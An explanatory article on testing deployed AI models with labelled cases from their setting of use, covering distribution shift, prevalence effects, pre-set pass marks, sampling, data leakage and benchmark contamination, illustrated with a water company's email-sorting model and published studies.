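# Testing a deployed AI model on labelled cases from the setting where it is used

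## What a test on labelled cases can show about a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that is in use, such as a classifier that flags suspicious X-rays in a hospital or a language model that replies to written questions from a company's customers. Testing a model on labelled cases means giving it inputs whose correct answers are already known and counting how often its outputs match them. The accuracy figures that developers publish come from tests like this, run before release on their own data. The hospital or company may give the model rather different inputs, so those figures may not hold there.

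Nearly all current models get their abilities from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The model's training context consists of the population those examples cover, the form of the inputs, the equipment, the period and the definition of the task. Its deployment context consists of the same features in the place where people use the model. A test case is an input paired with a reference answer, which is the answer that testers treat as correct, however they got it. For example, a test case could be an X-ray with a radiologist's verdict, or a customer's question with a reply that a specialist has approved.

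A model can score well on its own training examples by fitting their accidents, much as a pupil can memorise last year's exam paper. Developers therefore keep some cases held-out, meaning out of training, out of the tuning of settings and out of the choice between rival versions. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, are strict about that choice: once a score has helped somebody pick a model, the cases behind it count as development data. With n held-out cases the measured error is an average:

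error = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, y is the reference answer, and L is the penalty for a mismatch between them. In the simplest case, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If testers drew the cases fairly from some source, this average estimates the error on further cases from that source, but not necessarily on cases from any other.

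### What a random split leaves out

Held-out cases usually come from shuffling one dataset and setting part of it aside. Both parts then come from the same hospitals, scanners and months, and were labelled by the same people. So any peculiarity of the dataset that helps the model guess in training will also help it in the test.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays from several sites and tested it on 2,256 randomly held-out patients. The model's c-statistic was 0.78. (The c-statistic, also called AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) It fell to 0.67 when the team matched fracture and non-fracture cases on age, gender, body mass index, recent falls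 and pain, and to 0.52 when they also matched on scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order. Very little of the original score seems to have come from signs of fracture in the bone. The random split could not reveal this because the link between scanner and fracture was present in both the training and test data.

Shuffling also causes problems when one person supplies many records. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 snippets of brain recording from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Shuffling the snippets puts data from the same person in both the training and test sets. They advise deciding first what will be new at deployment (a patient, a device, a hospital) and holding out whole units of that kind. Repeating the wrong split many times makes the estimate steadier, but it still doesn't measure performance on new units.

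A test on development data can still be useful. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, discuss T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester to predict heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If the model is to be used in the hospital that supplied the data, a careful test on those data may be enough, provided the dataset is large and the testers correct for overfitting. The model would need a separate test for use in London, and results from Australia would add little for either city. They conclude that calling a model "valid" is meaningless without stating the population and setting it is valid for.

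### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference in statistical make-up between the training data and the deployment data. Here, p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is correct, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be correct given the input.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. The images are darker, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. This kind of shift can change a model's accuracy. Suppose a camera model is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images. If 90% of the images in the setting where it was trained are day images, its accuracy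 there is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. At a depot with equal numbers of day and night images, its accuracy is 77.5%.

In label shift, by contrast, the frequencies of the answers, p(y), change, while the inputs typical of each answer, p(x|y), stay the same. Flu is the standard example, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses it. Far more patients in a waiting room have flu in January than in July, but flu causes the same fever and cough in both months.

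Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the right answer for the same input changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks, which Americans call by different names in different regions. The right answer can also change over time, after a language model has been trained. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain rather than Inter Miami.

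Real settings mix the three kinds of shift. The definitions matter mainly because they explain why labels are worth paying for. Statistical tests can detect a change in p(x) without labels by comparing training inputs with deployment inputs. But Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. Comparing the inputs would then show no change even though every answer was wrong, and only cases with current reference answers could reveal the errors.

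### The same classifier at two prevalences

Label shift can make a model far less useful without changing its headline score. For example, a classifier might have 90% sensitivity (it flags 90 of every 100 people who have a disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90 of every 100 who do not). In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and the classifier flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 who are well. So 180 of its 260 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 69%.

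Now move it to a screening programme where 2% have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 20 are ill and it flags 18, while 980 are well and it flags 98. Only 18 of 116 flags are right, or about 16%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would see no change. But a nurse following up the flags would find that about five in six were false alarms.

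*AETHER* describes a smartphone video system for checking the blood supply of transplanted tissue. Its positive predictive value was 0.71 among the study's patients, 24% of whom had a blood supply problem. At a more typical prevalence of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity imply a value of about 0.29. This projection assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes, which is true under pure label shift but not guaranteed with real patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed sensitivity or specificity varying with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. A hospital can therefore use the formula to estimate the system's positive predictive value, but it still needs local cases to check that estimate.

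### A measurement from orthodontics

Özcan and Allaf (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning Architectures for Cephalometric Landmark Detection*, measured the gap in performance between the training setting and a new setting for models that mark anatomical points on side-view X-rays of the skull. Orthodontists compute angles from these points to plan treatment, and the field commonly accepts an error of up to 2 mm.

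The researchers used two public datasets with 19 landmarks in common. ISBI 2015 has 400 images from one machine, and Aariz has 1,000 images from seven. They trained four model designs on each dataset using the same training procedure, then tested every trained model on held-out images from both. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which are numbers that set the random parts of training. Their main measure was the mean distance in millimetres between the model's predicted point and the reference point.

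| Design | Trained on Aariz, tested on Aariz | Trained on Aariz, tested on ISBI | Trained on ISBI, tested on ISBI | Trained on ISBI, tested on Aariz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet-style network | 2.47 | 11.13 | 4.12 | 21.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 2.75 | 12.01 | 4.40 | 22.15 |
| Vision Transformer | 2.67 | 8.67 | 5.11 | 20.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.04 | 7.73 | 5.55 | 23.07 |

Özcan and Allaf also counted the share of landmarks that fell within 2 mm. On the home dataset, this share was 63.7% for the best of the four designs and 37.6% for ResNet-50. On the other dataset, it ranged from 5.8% to 17.4% across the four. These shares come from only one seed, and Özcan and Allaf treat them as descriptive. They still support the claim that performance fell sharply, because the three-seed errors in the table rose by far more than they varied between seeds (from 2.47 ± 0.12 mm to 11.13 ± 1.54 mm for the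 HRNet-style network). But they are not enough to rank the designs on the other dataset or to predict performance at another clinic.

A buyer who chose the design with the best score on Aariz would have chosen badly for ISBI. The HRNet-style network was the most accurate on Aariz but second worst on ISBI, while ResNet-50 went from last to first.

This is a harsh test, though. With the shared training recipe, every design was less accurate even on the dataset it was trained on than published systems, which reach errors of about 1.2–1.5 mm on ISBI. Özcan and Allaf also note that other teams have usually reported smaller drops. The two datasets differ in machines, patients and labelling, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Labelling probably contributed little, because senior and junior orthodontists differed by only 0.53 mm on average on Aariz.

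### Three questions behind one score

Suppose a hospital tests a newly installed model and gets 80% where the vendor reported 90%. The installation may be faulty, for example because it uses an outdated version of the model or shrinks the images too far. The scanner or the patients may differ from those used in training. Or the cases may just be hard, and 80% may be plenty for the job. This raises three questions: whether the right model is running properly, whether the setting matches the one it was built for, and whether the model is good enough there.

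A single score cannot answer all three questions, because faults and mismatches both change it and their effects can cancel out. The camera model, for example, scored 91.5% in its training context. At a site that works only in daylight, it should score 95%. If a software fault lowered that by three and a half points, the model would score 91.5% again, even though the setting was different and the installation was broken.

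*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in online retail. A model predicts which customers will leave, and the logs suddenly record fewer page visits by younger users. The cause could be an advertising campaign for older shoppers, which is harmless; a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining; or a silent change in the database format, which needs a repair. Labelled cases would show whether the predictions had got worse, but not whether the competitor's sale or the database change was responsible. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) simulated data faults. They generally got better estimates of current performance, and of what a repair would gain, when they treated changes in the population and faults in the data pipeline separately.

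Labelled cases from the deployment context directly show whether the model is good enough there, provided there is a standard to judge it by. Other questions are better answered in other ways. Rerunning unchanged cases and comparing the outputs with earlier ones is a good way to catch a broken installation, while freshly drawn cases are better for judging current use. Comparing the settings themselves shows whether they match. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, eight models had AUCs of 0.94–0.96 on internal test data and 0.63–0.85 at two outside sites. The five radiologists in the study also fell, from 0.92 to 0.75 and 0.67, so the outside cases were probably harder for everyone, and the models' drop does not by itself show a failure to transfer.

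A good score does not prove that the cases match the training data either. Özcan and Allaf also trained the Vision Transformer on six of the Aariz machines and tested it on the seventh, for each machine in turn. Error on the unseen machine ranged from 1.89 to 7.94 mm, and the lowest figure was below the model's 2.67 mm error on machines it had trained on. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at three reference hospitals. The reference hospitals stood in for the model's training data, which came from elsewhere. All four of their measures showed a large shift at both hospitals, but AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03–0.05 at the other. By one of the measures, the shift was twice as large at the hospital where AUC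 rose. A change in the inputs hurts performance only if it brings more cases of the kinds the model gets wrong. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, call a shift that does not hurt performance benign, and warn that tests which compare only the inputs can raise false alarms over it.

A model can also fail in the context it was trained for, as the camera model does if its users need 93%. All four orthodontic designs had mean errors above 2 mm on their own datasets. A match between the two contexts means only that the old score should roughly carry over, and that score may have been poor.

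When users can ask a language model anything, it is hard to define what it means for test cases to match the setting where the model is used. What users type depends on the interface and on the model's previous replies, so specifying a probability distribution over inputs does not ensure that future conversations will follow it, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues. The paper describes better prospects for a bounded workflow, such as a model that only sorts incoming complaints. It recommends that regulators require performance claims to state explicitly which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions they cover.

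## Stating the intended setting and the pass mark before testing

A test can only support or contradict a definite claim, so the people responsible for a model should write the claim down before they collect any cases. A usable claim has this form:

*This version of the model, in this configuration, reaches at least this level on this metric, for cases from this population over this period.*

Suppose a water company in Wales uses a language model to sort customers' emails. Urgent emails report a lost supply, contaminated water or a leak that threatens a building, and a duty team has to answer them within hours. Ordinary emails can wait three days. The company might claim that version 4.2 of the model, with prompt 17 and no access to customer records, flags at least 95% of urgent emails and at most 10% of ordinary ones. The claim would cover emails in English or Welsh that reached the company's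 public address from September to November.

If the company rewrites the prompt, it has a new claim to test. The dates of the test emails matter too, because the company wants to know how the model will do this winter, when frozen pipes burst and customers write about different things. It can't learn that from autumn emails. It could add emails from last winter, or accept and record that the test doesn't cover winter.

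Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against starting from whatever data are available. In their example, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. Ranking the companies by these figures would not show whose system was safer, even if the counts were accurate, because one company may have tested on quiet suburban roads and another in a crowded city centre.

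### What the claim must specify

| What to specify | The water company's entry | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2 | The vendor's release notes, or the version label that comes back with each output |
| Configuration | Prompt 17, no tools, fixed settings | The company's own code and settings files |
| Users | Household and business customers | Account records |
| Input sources and equipment | The public email address, but not web forms or phone transcripts | Routing rules; for scanners or cameras, the equipment inventory |
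| Languages | English and Welsh | A sample of recent messages |
| Excluded cases | Emails that contain only a photograph | The vendor's instructions for use, and the routing rules |
| Task and label definition | What counts as "urgent" | The duty team's written procedure |
| Period | September to November | Dates in the email log |

A model's documented use can differ from its actual use, so checking both is worthwhile. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a US professional body, runs a recognition programme for sites that use AI on medical images. Under ACR's *ARCH AI Attestation Information*, these sites record each model's purpose and either its inclusion criteria or its routing rules, the automatic instructions that determine which scans it receives. A vendor might intend a model for adults while the routing rule sends it every chest X-ray, including children's. The hospital then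 has to change the rule or test the model on children's X-rays as well.

Label definitions can differ in the same way. If the vendor trained a model to label an email urgent when it needed a reply within a day, the model's labels will not always match those of a duty team that measures urgency in hours, even when the model works as the vendor intended.

### Operational design domains

The most developed statements of intended setting come from automated driving. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work, including area, weather, road types and traffic. The ODD of a driverless taxi might cover the mapped streets of one city at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, but not in snow or thick fog.

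A person or a program can check conditions like these while the system is running. If fog comes down, the taxi has left its ODD and should stop, and the results of tests in clear weather no longer apply. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the claim, so any conclusion about a wider domain needs further evidence. Users of other models can run similar checks. A hospital's software can refuse images from a scanner that is not on the list, and the water company's can detect an email in Polish and send it to a person.

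The claim needs to include how often each permitted condition is expected to occur, as well as the limits on what is permitted. Two sites could both permit "day and night", but the camera model in the previous section would be less accurate at the site that took more of its images at night.

Lin and colleagues make a similar point about exposure, meaning how many chances a system has had to fail. They discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. Knowing the mileage made it possible to compare crash rates, but the validity of the comparison still depended on matching the places and driving conditions. Their paper is an argument about method, not an experiment, and they leave open how well the approach transfers outside driving. It should transfer best where software can recognise the limits of its intended setting.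 An open-ended chatbot is a harder case, because software cannot reliably tell what a user will do with an answer.

### When the training data is unknown

A hospital buying an X-ray classifier can ask which patients and scanners the training images came from. General-purpose language models are trained on enormous collections of text and other material, which their developers usually describe only in outline. A buyer therefore can't list the populations, sources and periods the data covers, so "the context the model was trained for" doesn't have its usual meaning.

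The developer's documents are a partial substitute. They may state which uses the developer intends and which tasks and languages it tuned or evaluated the model for. The EU AI Act's definition of "intended purpose", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, includes the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider states them in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. For the water company, a published evaluation on short Welsh messages would be useful evidence. A brochure that lists "customer service" among the intended uses would be much weaker evidence, because the developer may never have tested the model on anything like the company's emails.

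The company also knows one part of the model's development in full, the writing of its prompt. If its staff wrote prompt 17 by trying out wordings on 200 English emails from August, those emails are the prompt's development data. Even if the company knows nothing about the model's original training, it can see that Welsh emails from November differ from those emails in language and season.

Nobody outside the developer can measure how far the company's emails differ from the model's training text, or list the conditions that were rare in that text. If the model does badly in Welsh, the company can't tell whether the training text had too little Welsh or these particular emails are hard. Nor can it rule out that a public benchmark was in the training text, which would inflate the model's score on that benchmark. Recent private emails are less likely to have this problem. Labelled cases can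 still test the company's claim, because the claim is about its own emails and not about training.

### Choosing the metric

The metric should match what people will do with the output. For a model that outlines a kidney on a scan, a suitable metric is the overlap between its outline and an expert's. For a model that detects lung nodules, testers might report the share of nodules it finds and the number of false findings per image.

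For yes-or-no decisions, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend reporting both metrics that describe the model, such as sensitivity and specificity, and metrics that describe what its result means for a patient, such as positive predictive value.

Prevalence in published studies can be misleading. According to Klontzas and colleagues, studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use a set of cases in which about half have the disease, mainly because this keeps the studies small. In such a study, the disease classifier from the previous section would have a positive predictive value of 90%, compared with about 16% in the screening programme. ACR's AI Central website has a calculator that predicts how a commercial product will perform at a practice's own prevalence.

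Overall accuracy is a poor choice when one answer is rare. If 4% of the water company's emails are urgent, a program that labels every email ordinary is 96% accurate and useless. For conditions that affect fewer than 40% of patients, Klontzas and colleagues strongly prefer the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The useless program scores zero on this measure. But the formula gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, though they rarely do equal harm. The c-statistic, or AUC, summarises how well a model ranks cases across all possible cut-offs, but a hospital uses only one. Klontzas and colleagues consider it useful for comparing models, but warn that a change in it has little direct clinical meaning.

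### Setting the pass mark from the costs of errors

A more direct approach is to set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity from what each kind of error costs. For every 1,000 cases:

cost of errors = 1,000 × [prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm]

Suppose the water company estimates that a missed urgent email costs it £150 on average, in compensation and extra damage, and that a false alarm costs £3 of the duty team's time. Out of 1,000 emails, 40 are urgent. The company's current keyword filter finds 80% of the urgent emails and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Its 8 misses cost £1,200 and its 48 false alarms cost £144, for a total of £1,344.

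The managers decide that the language model is worth having only if it cuts this cost by at least half, to £672 or less. To do so, it needs a sensitivity of at least 91.2% if its specificity is 95%, 93.6% if its specificity is 90%, and 98.4% if its specificity is 80%. The duty team can handle about 100 false alarms per 1,000 emails, so the company sets the minimum specificity at 90% and rounds the minimum sensitivity up to 95%. A model that only just passes will miss 2 urgent emails and raise 96 false alarms, at a cost of £588.

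The £150 is a guess, but the comparison with the filter does not depend much on it. A model at the pass mark prevents 6 of the filter's misses and adds 48 false alarms, so it is cheaper than the filter as long as a miss costs more than eight times as much as a false alarm. The company estimates that a miss costs fifty times as much.

Prevalence matters more. When 4% of emails are urgent, raising sensitivity by one percentage point saves £60 per 1,000 emails, and raising specificity by one point saves about £29. If only 1% were urgent, a point of sensitivity would save £15 and a point of specificity about £30, so the company would have more reason to reduce false alarms than missed urgent emails.

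A model with a true sensitivity below 95% can also reach 95% in a test by luck. The claim should therefore state how sure the company needs to be that the true sensitivity is at least 95%, which determines how many cases it must label.

### A pass mark for each important slice

A model can pass on average while failing badly in a small group. Suppose that 90% of the urgent emails are in English and 10% are in Welsh, and that the model finds 97% of the English ones and 77% of the Welsh ones. Its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%, so it passes, even though it misses nearly one in four urgent emails in Welsh. A separate minimum sensitivity for Welsh emails would have caught this.

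The minimum sensitivity can differ between slices, because some missed emails do more harm than others. A customer who uses a dialysis machine at home needs a reliable water supply for treatment, so missing their email could do far more harm than missing a report of a leaking garden tap. The company could require a higher sensitivity for such customers. It could also send all their emails straight to a person and list them in the claim as excluded cases.

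### Why the mark has to come first

If people choose the metric after they have seen the results, they can often find one that the model passes. If a poor model has a 10% chance of passing each of five unrelated metrics by luck, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Metrics computed on the same cases are related, so the real figure would usually be lower, but still above 10%.

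The same goes for the cut-off, the score above which a classifier flags a case. If the scores are accurate probabilities, flagging an email with probability p of being urgent saves money when p × £150 is greater than (1 − p) × £3, which means when p is above about 2%. The duty team's capacity may force the company to choose a higher cut-off. The cut-off is part of the configuration, so if the company adjusts it to improve the test result, the test cases become development data and the company needs new ones to check the adjusted model.

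A written pass mark also limits the influence of whoever runs the test. Lin and colleagues point out that a system's operator often has the most complete data about it and also an interest in the outcome. They would still let operators take part, since outsiders may be unable to run a meaningful test without them, but they want operators to disclose their definitions and methods. A dated claim lets an outsider check whether the pass mark was changed. If the company later finds that it set the wrong mark, it can write a new claim and test that on fresh cases, keeping the first result on record.

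### What current rules require

The EU AI Act will make parts of this a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 10* in the European Commission's consolidated text, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. As far as the intended purpose requires, they must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. Under *Recital 122* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a provider that has trained and tested a system on data reflecting that setting should be presumed to meet the relevant data requirement. A provider that builds on another company's language model may struggle to show that the training data reflect the setting.

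*Article 9*, also in the European Commission's text, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The article gives no figures, so each provider has to choose and justify its own.

These articles are binding law, but their duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include recruitment and credit assessment, and the regulated products include medical devices. The date for Annex III uses was 2 August 2026 until an amending regulation came into force in July 2026.

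Professional guidance recommends local testing, but it is not legally binding. Klontzas and colleagues advise radiologists to test a tool on local data even if it has the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that represents the place of deployment. The two organisations plan a voluntary certification programme based on this advice.

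In May 2026, ACR's council approved a joint practice parameter, or professional guideline, for AI in medical imaging (Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine [SIIM], 2026). ACR describes it as a set of steps that imaging facilities can follow, including keeping an inventory of AI tools with their versions and intended uses, running local acceptance tests before deployment, and defining "stop rules" for use afterwards. An acceptance test is a test that a model's user runs before relying on the model, with the pass mark set in advance.

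The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and covers all industries. The "Measure" part of its first version (2023) includes demonstrating performance in conditions similar to deployment and documenting the limits of generalising beyond the conditions of development. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that NIST intends the framework mainly for internal use. They propose assessment by outsiders to avoid conflicts of interest, but have so far tried their scheme on only two systems, a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency.

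## Drawing test cases from the setting of use

The water company's claim is about emails that reach its public address from September to November, so its test cases should come from those emails, and each email should have a known chance of selection. Five hundred emails that staff remember would not be a representative sample, because people remember the odd and alarming ones.

### From a list of inputs to a locked test set

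The company first needs a sampling frame, which is a list of every input that the claim covers. Here, that is every email in the public address's log except those the claim excludes. The list should match what the model will receive, so it should leave out any emails that a spam filter removes before they reach the model.

The company then numbers the emails and uses a random number generator to pick the sample, keeping the seed so that somebody else can repeat the draw. Taking the latest cases is easier, but the sample then covers a shorter period. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial chest X-ray model at a hospital group in Ontario, using the 250 most recent X-rays as their general sample. The group handles about 40,000 studies a year, so 250 in a row may cover only a few days.

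If a server logged one email twice, the company should delete the copy before drawing test cases. But after a water main bursts, 300 households may send nearly the same message, and the model will have to sort all 300. The company should keep these emails, because deleting 299 of them would make bursts rarer in the test than in real traffic. It should also record that they belong to one incident, because 20 sampled emails about one burst are weak evidence of how the model handles other incidents.

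Each case also needs a record of its source, date, language, any edits and its probability of selection. The company gives the set a version number, restricts access to it and stores a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters a file. If a labeller later corrects a reference answer, the set becomes a new version, and the company should rescore old outputs on it before comparing them with new ones.

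### Where the cases can come from

| Source | What it represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recent logs of the model in use | Current users and inputs | Other seasons, and users who gave up on the system |
| A predecessor's logs | The same task under an older system | Inputs that the older system blocked, and new habits that the new one creates |
| Cases that staff flag as they work | Real cases, even where no archive exists | Cases that nobody noticed or had time to flag |
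| Cases that experts write | Rare or dangerous situations that they can foresee | Real spelling and phrasing, surprises, and how often each situation occurs |
| Synthetic cases from a program or model | Any combination of conditions, in any number | The frequencies and the mess of real inputs |

The company's keyword filter, the language model's predecessor, flags 80 of every 1,000 emails, including 32 of the 40 urgent ones. If the company took its urgent test cases only from the flagged emails in the filter's logs, it would leave out the eight urgent emails that the filter misses, which may well be the hardest for the language model too.

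An older model can also influence the records. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about moving models from prototype to production. One practitioner tags the internet traffic that no model has served and retrains only on that, so that existing models' decisions don't bias the data. The same tag would be useful for choosing test cases.

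Flagging cases by hand is slow for rare conditions. Sanayei and colleagues added 160 hand-picked X-rays to their 250 recent ones. They estimated that radiologists flagging cases during routine work would collect over 80% of the full set in six months and 96% in a year, but that the rest would take up to three years. The hand-picked cases were still informative. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9%, but the model's sensitivity was 75.2% on the recent X-rays and only 50–52.5% on X-rays with critical, unusual or solitary findings. Sanayei and colleagues found many of the hand-picked cases by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "pneumothorax", so the search could easily miss findings that the radiologist had overlooked.

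Practitioners told Shome and colleagues that they use mock data to check that software runs, but that this data can't reproduce the scale and statistical make-up of production data.

A new deployment has no log to draw cases from. The company could start with records of customers asking for the same kind of help through another channel, such as phone transcripts, and add cases that its duty team writes to test for the most harmful mistakes. It could then open the service to a small group of customers and draw a proper sample from their emails. Until it has real traffic, it should report results for each type of case separately, because nobody yet knows how common each type will be.

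### The same person on both sides

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model or its developers before the test. This often happens when the same person supplies records to both the training and test data.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect on public datasets about Parkinson's disease. One has 195 voice recordings from 32 people. The AUC was 0.892 when they split the data by recording, and 0.780 when they kept all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Those two tests also weighted patients and healthy people differently, so the second dataset gives a cleaner comparison. It has 5,875 recordings from 42 patients and is used to predict how severe their symptoms are. Splitting by patient instead of by recording, with nothing else changed, lowered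 R², the share of variation that the model explains, from 0.105 to −0.037. A negative R² means that the model predicted worse than always guessing the average.

The gap can be larger in brain imaging. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes one team that got 94% accuracy when it split scans by slice and 66% when it split the same dataset by person.

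As a remedy, Baygin and colleagues advise holding out whole groups, such as people or hospitals. A buyer can ask the vendor which sites and dates the training data came from, and leave any patients in that data out of the test set. For the water company, suitable groups are customers and incidents. If staff used a customer's email while writing the prompt, the test set should not include a follow-up from that customer.

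Test labels can also leak while developers prepare the data. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a third dataset with 22,277 gene-activity measurements from each of 59 people. When they chose the measurements that best separated patients from healthy people before splitting the dataset, the AUC was 0.998. It was only 0.711 when they made that choice using just the training data. A developer should set the test cases aside before taking any step that uses the labels.

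### Near-duplicates

A copy of a training case may have a different file name, size or compression. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, looked for such copies in public collections of brain scans. They shrank each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, removed differences in brightness and contrast, and computed the correlation between every test image and every training image. They counted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.98 as duplicates. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had such a duplicate in the training data.

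They also tried a perceptual hash, a standard tool that reduces an image to a short code for its pattern of light and dark. In a collection of chest X-rays where their other checks found no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates. Scans of the same body part look alike, so it's worth trying a detector on clean data before trusting it.

Deleting the 460 images changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across nine model designs, but the test was still unsound. Of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from patients who also had images in the training data. An image's source also indicated whether it was labelled as a tumour. A program that used only file properties, such as dimensions and compression settings, separated tumour from no-tumour images with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each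 class). Testers therefore need to remove the duplicates and then split the data by patient and source.

### Public test items in a language model's training data

A language model's training text may include public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four public models on 20 benchmarks by letting each model keep writing after it had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average across the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But the researchers counted only word-for-word matches, so they may have missed other leaks.

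Reworded copies of test questions seem to be common in training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of the public training data of the model Olmo 3. For every problem in MBPP, a programming test, they found at least one training item that posed the same task or gave its solution in other words. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies they found. They then trained models on reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at about the rate such copies occur naturally. Scores rose by 10–11 points even on MuSR questions they had held back, so keeping half of a public benchmark secret is only a partial defence.

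New, private cases make a better test than public ones. In a small demonstration, *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions, while a stronger model scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and the stronger one 81%.

The water company's emails are already private, but sending them to a vendor whose terms allow training on customers' inputs would expose them, so the company should check those terms first. For tests that several vendors will take, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions that a trusted third party could hold the questions and run the evaluation. Whoever holds the questions can also retire each one after a fixed number of uses and replace it with a new one.

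### Tuning against the test set

Even a private test set becomes less reliable if people keep adjusting a model until it scores well on it. If staff try 20 prompts on 200 test cases, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 85%, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score nearly 90% on average. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the inflation is smaller.

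In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and compared choosing hyperparameters on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Tuning on the test set raised scores on every task, but often by less than other sources of noise. The ranking of models hardly changed when all of them had the same advantage. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for someone applying a pass mark, because an extra point or two can turn a fail into a pass.

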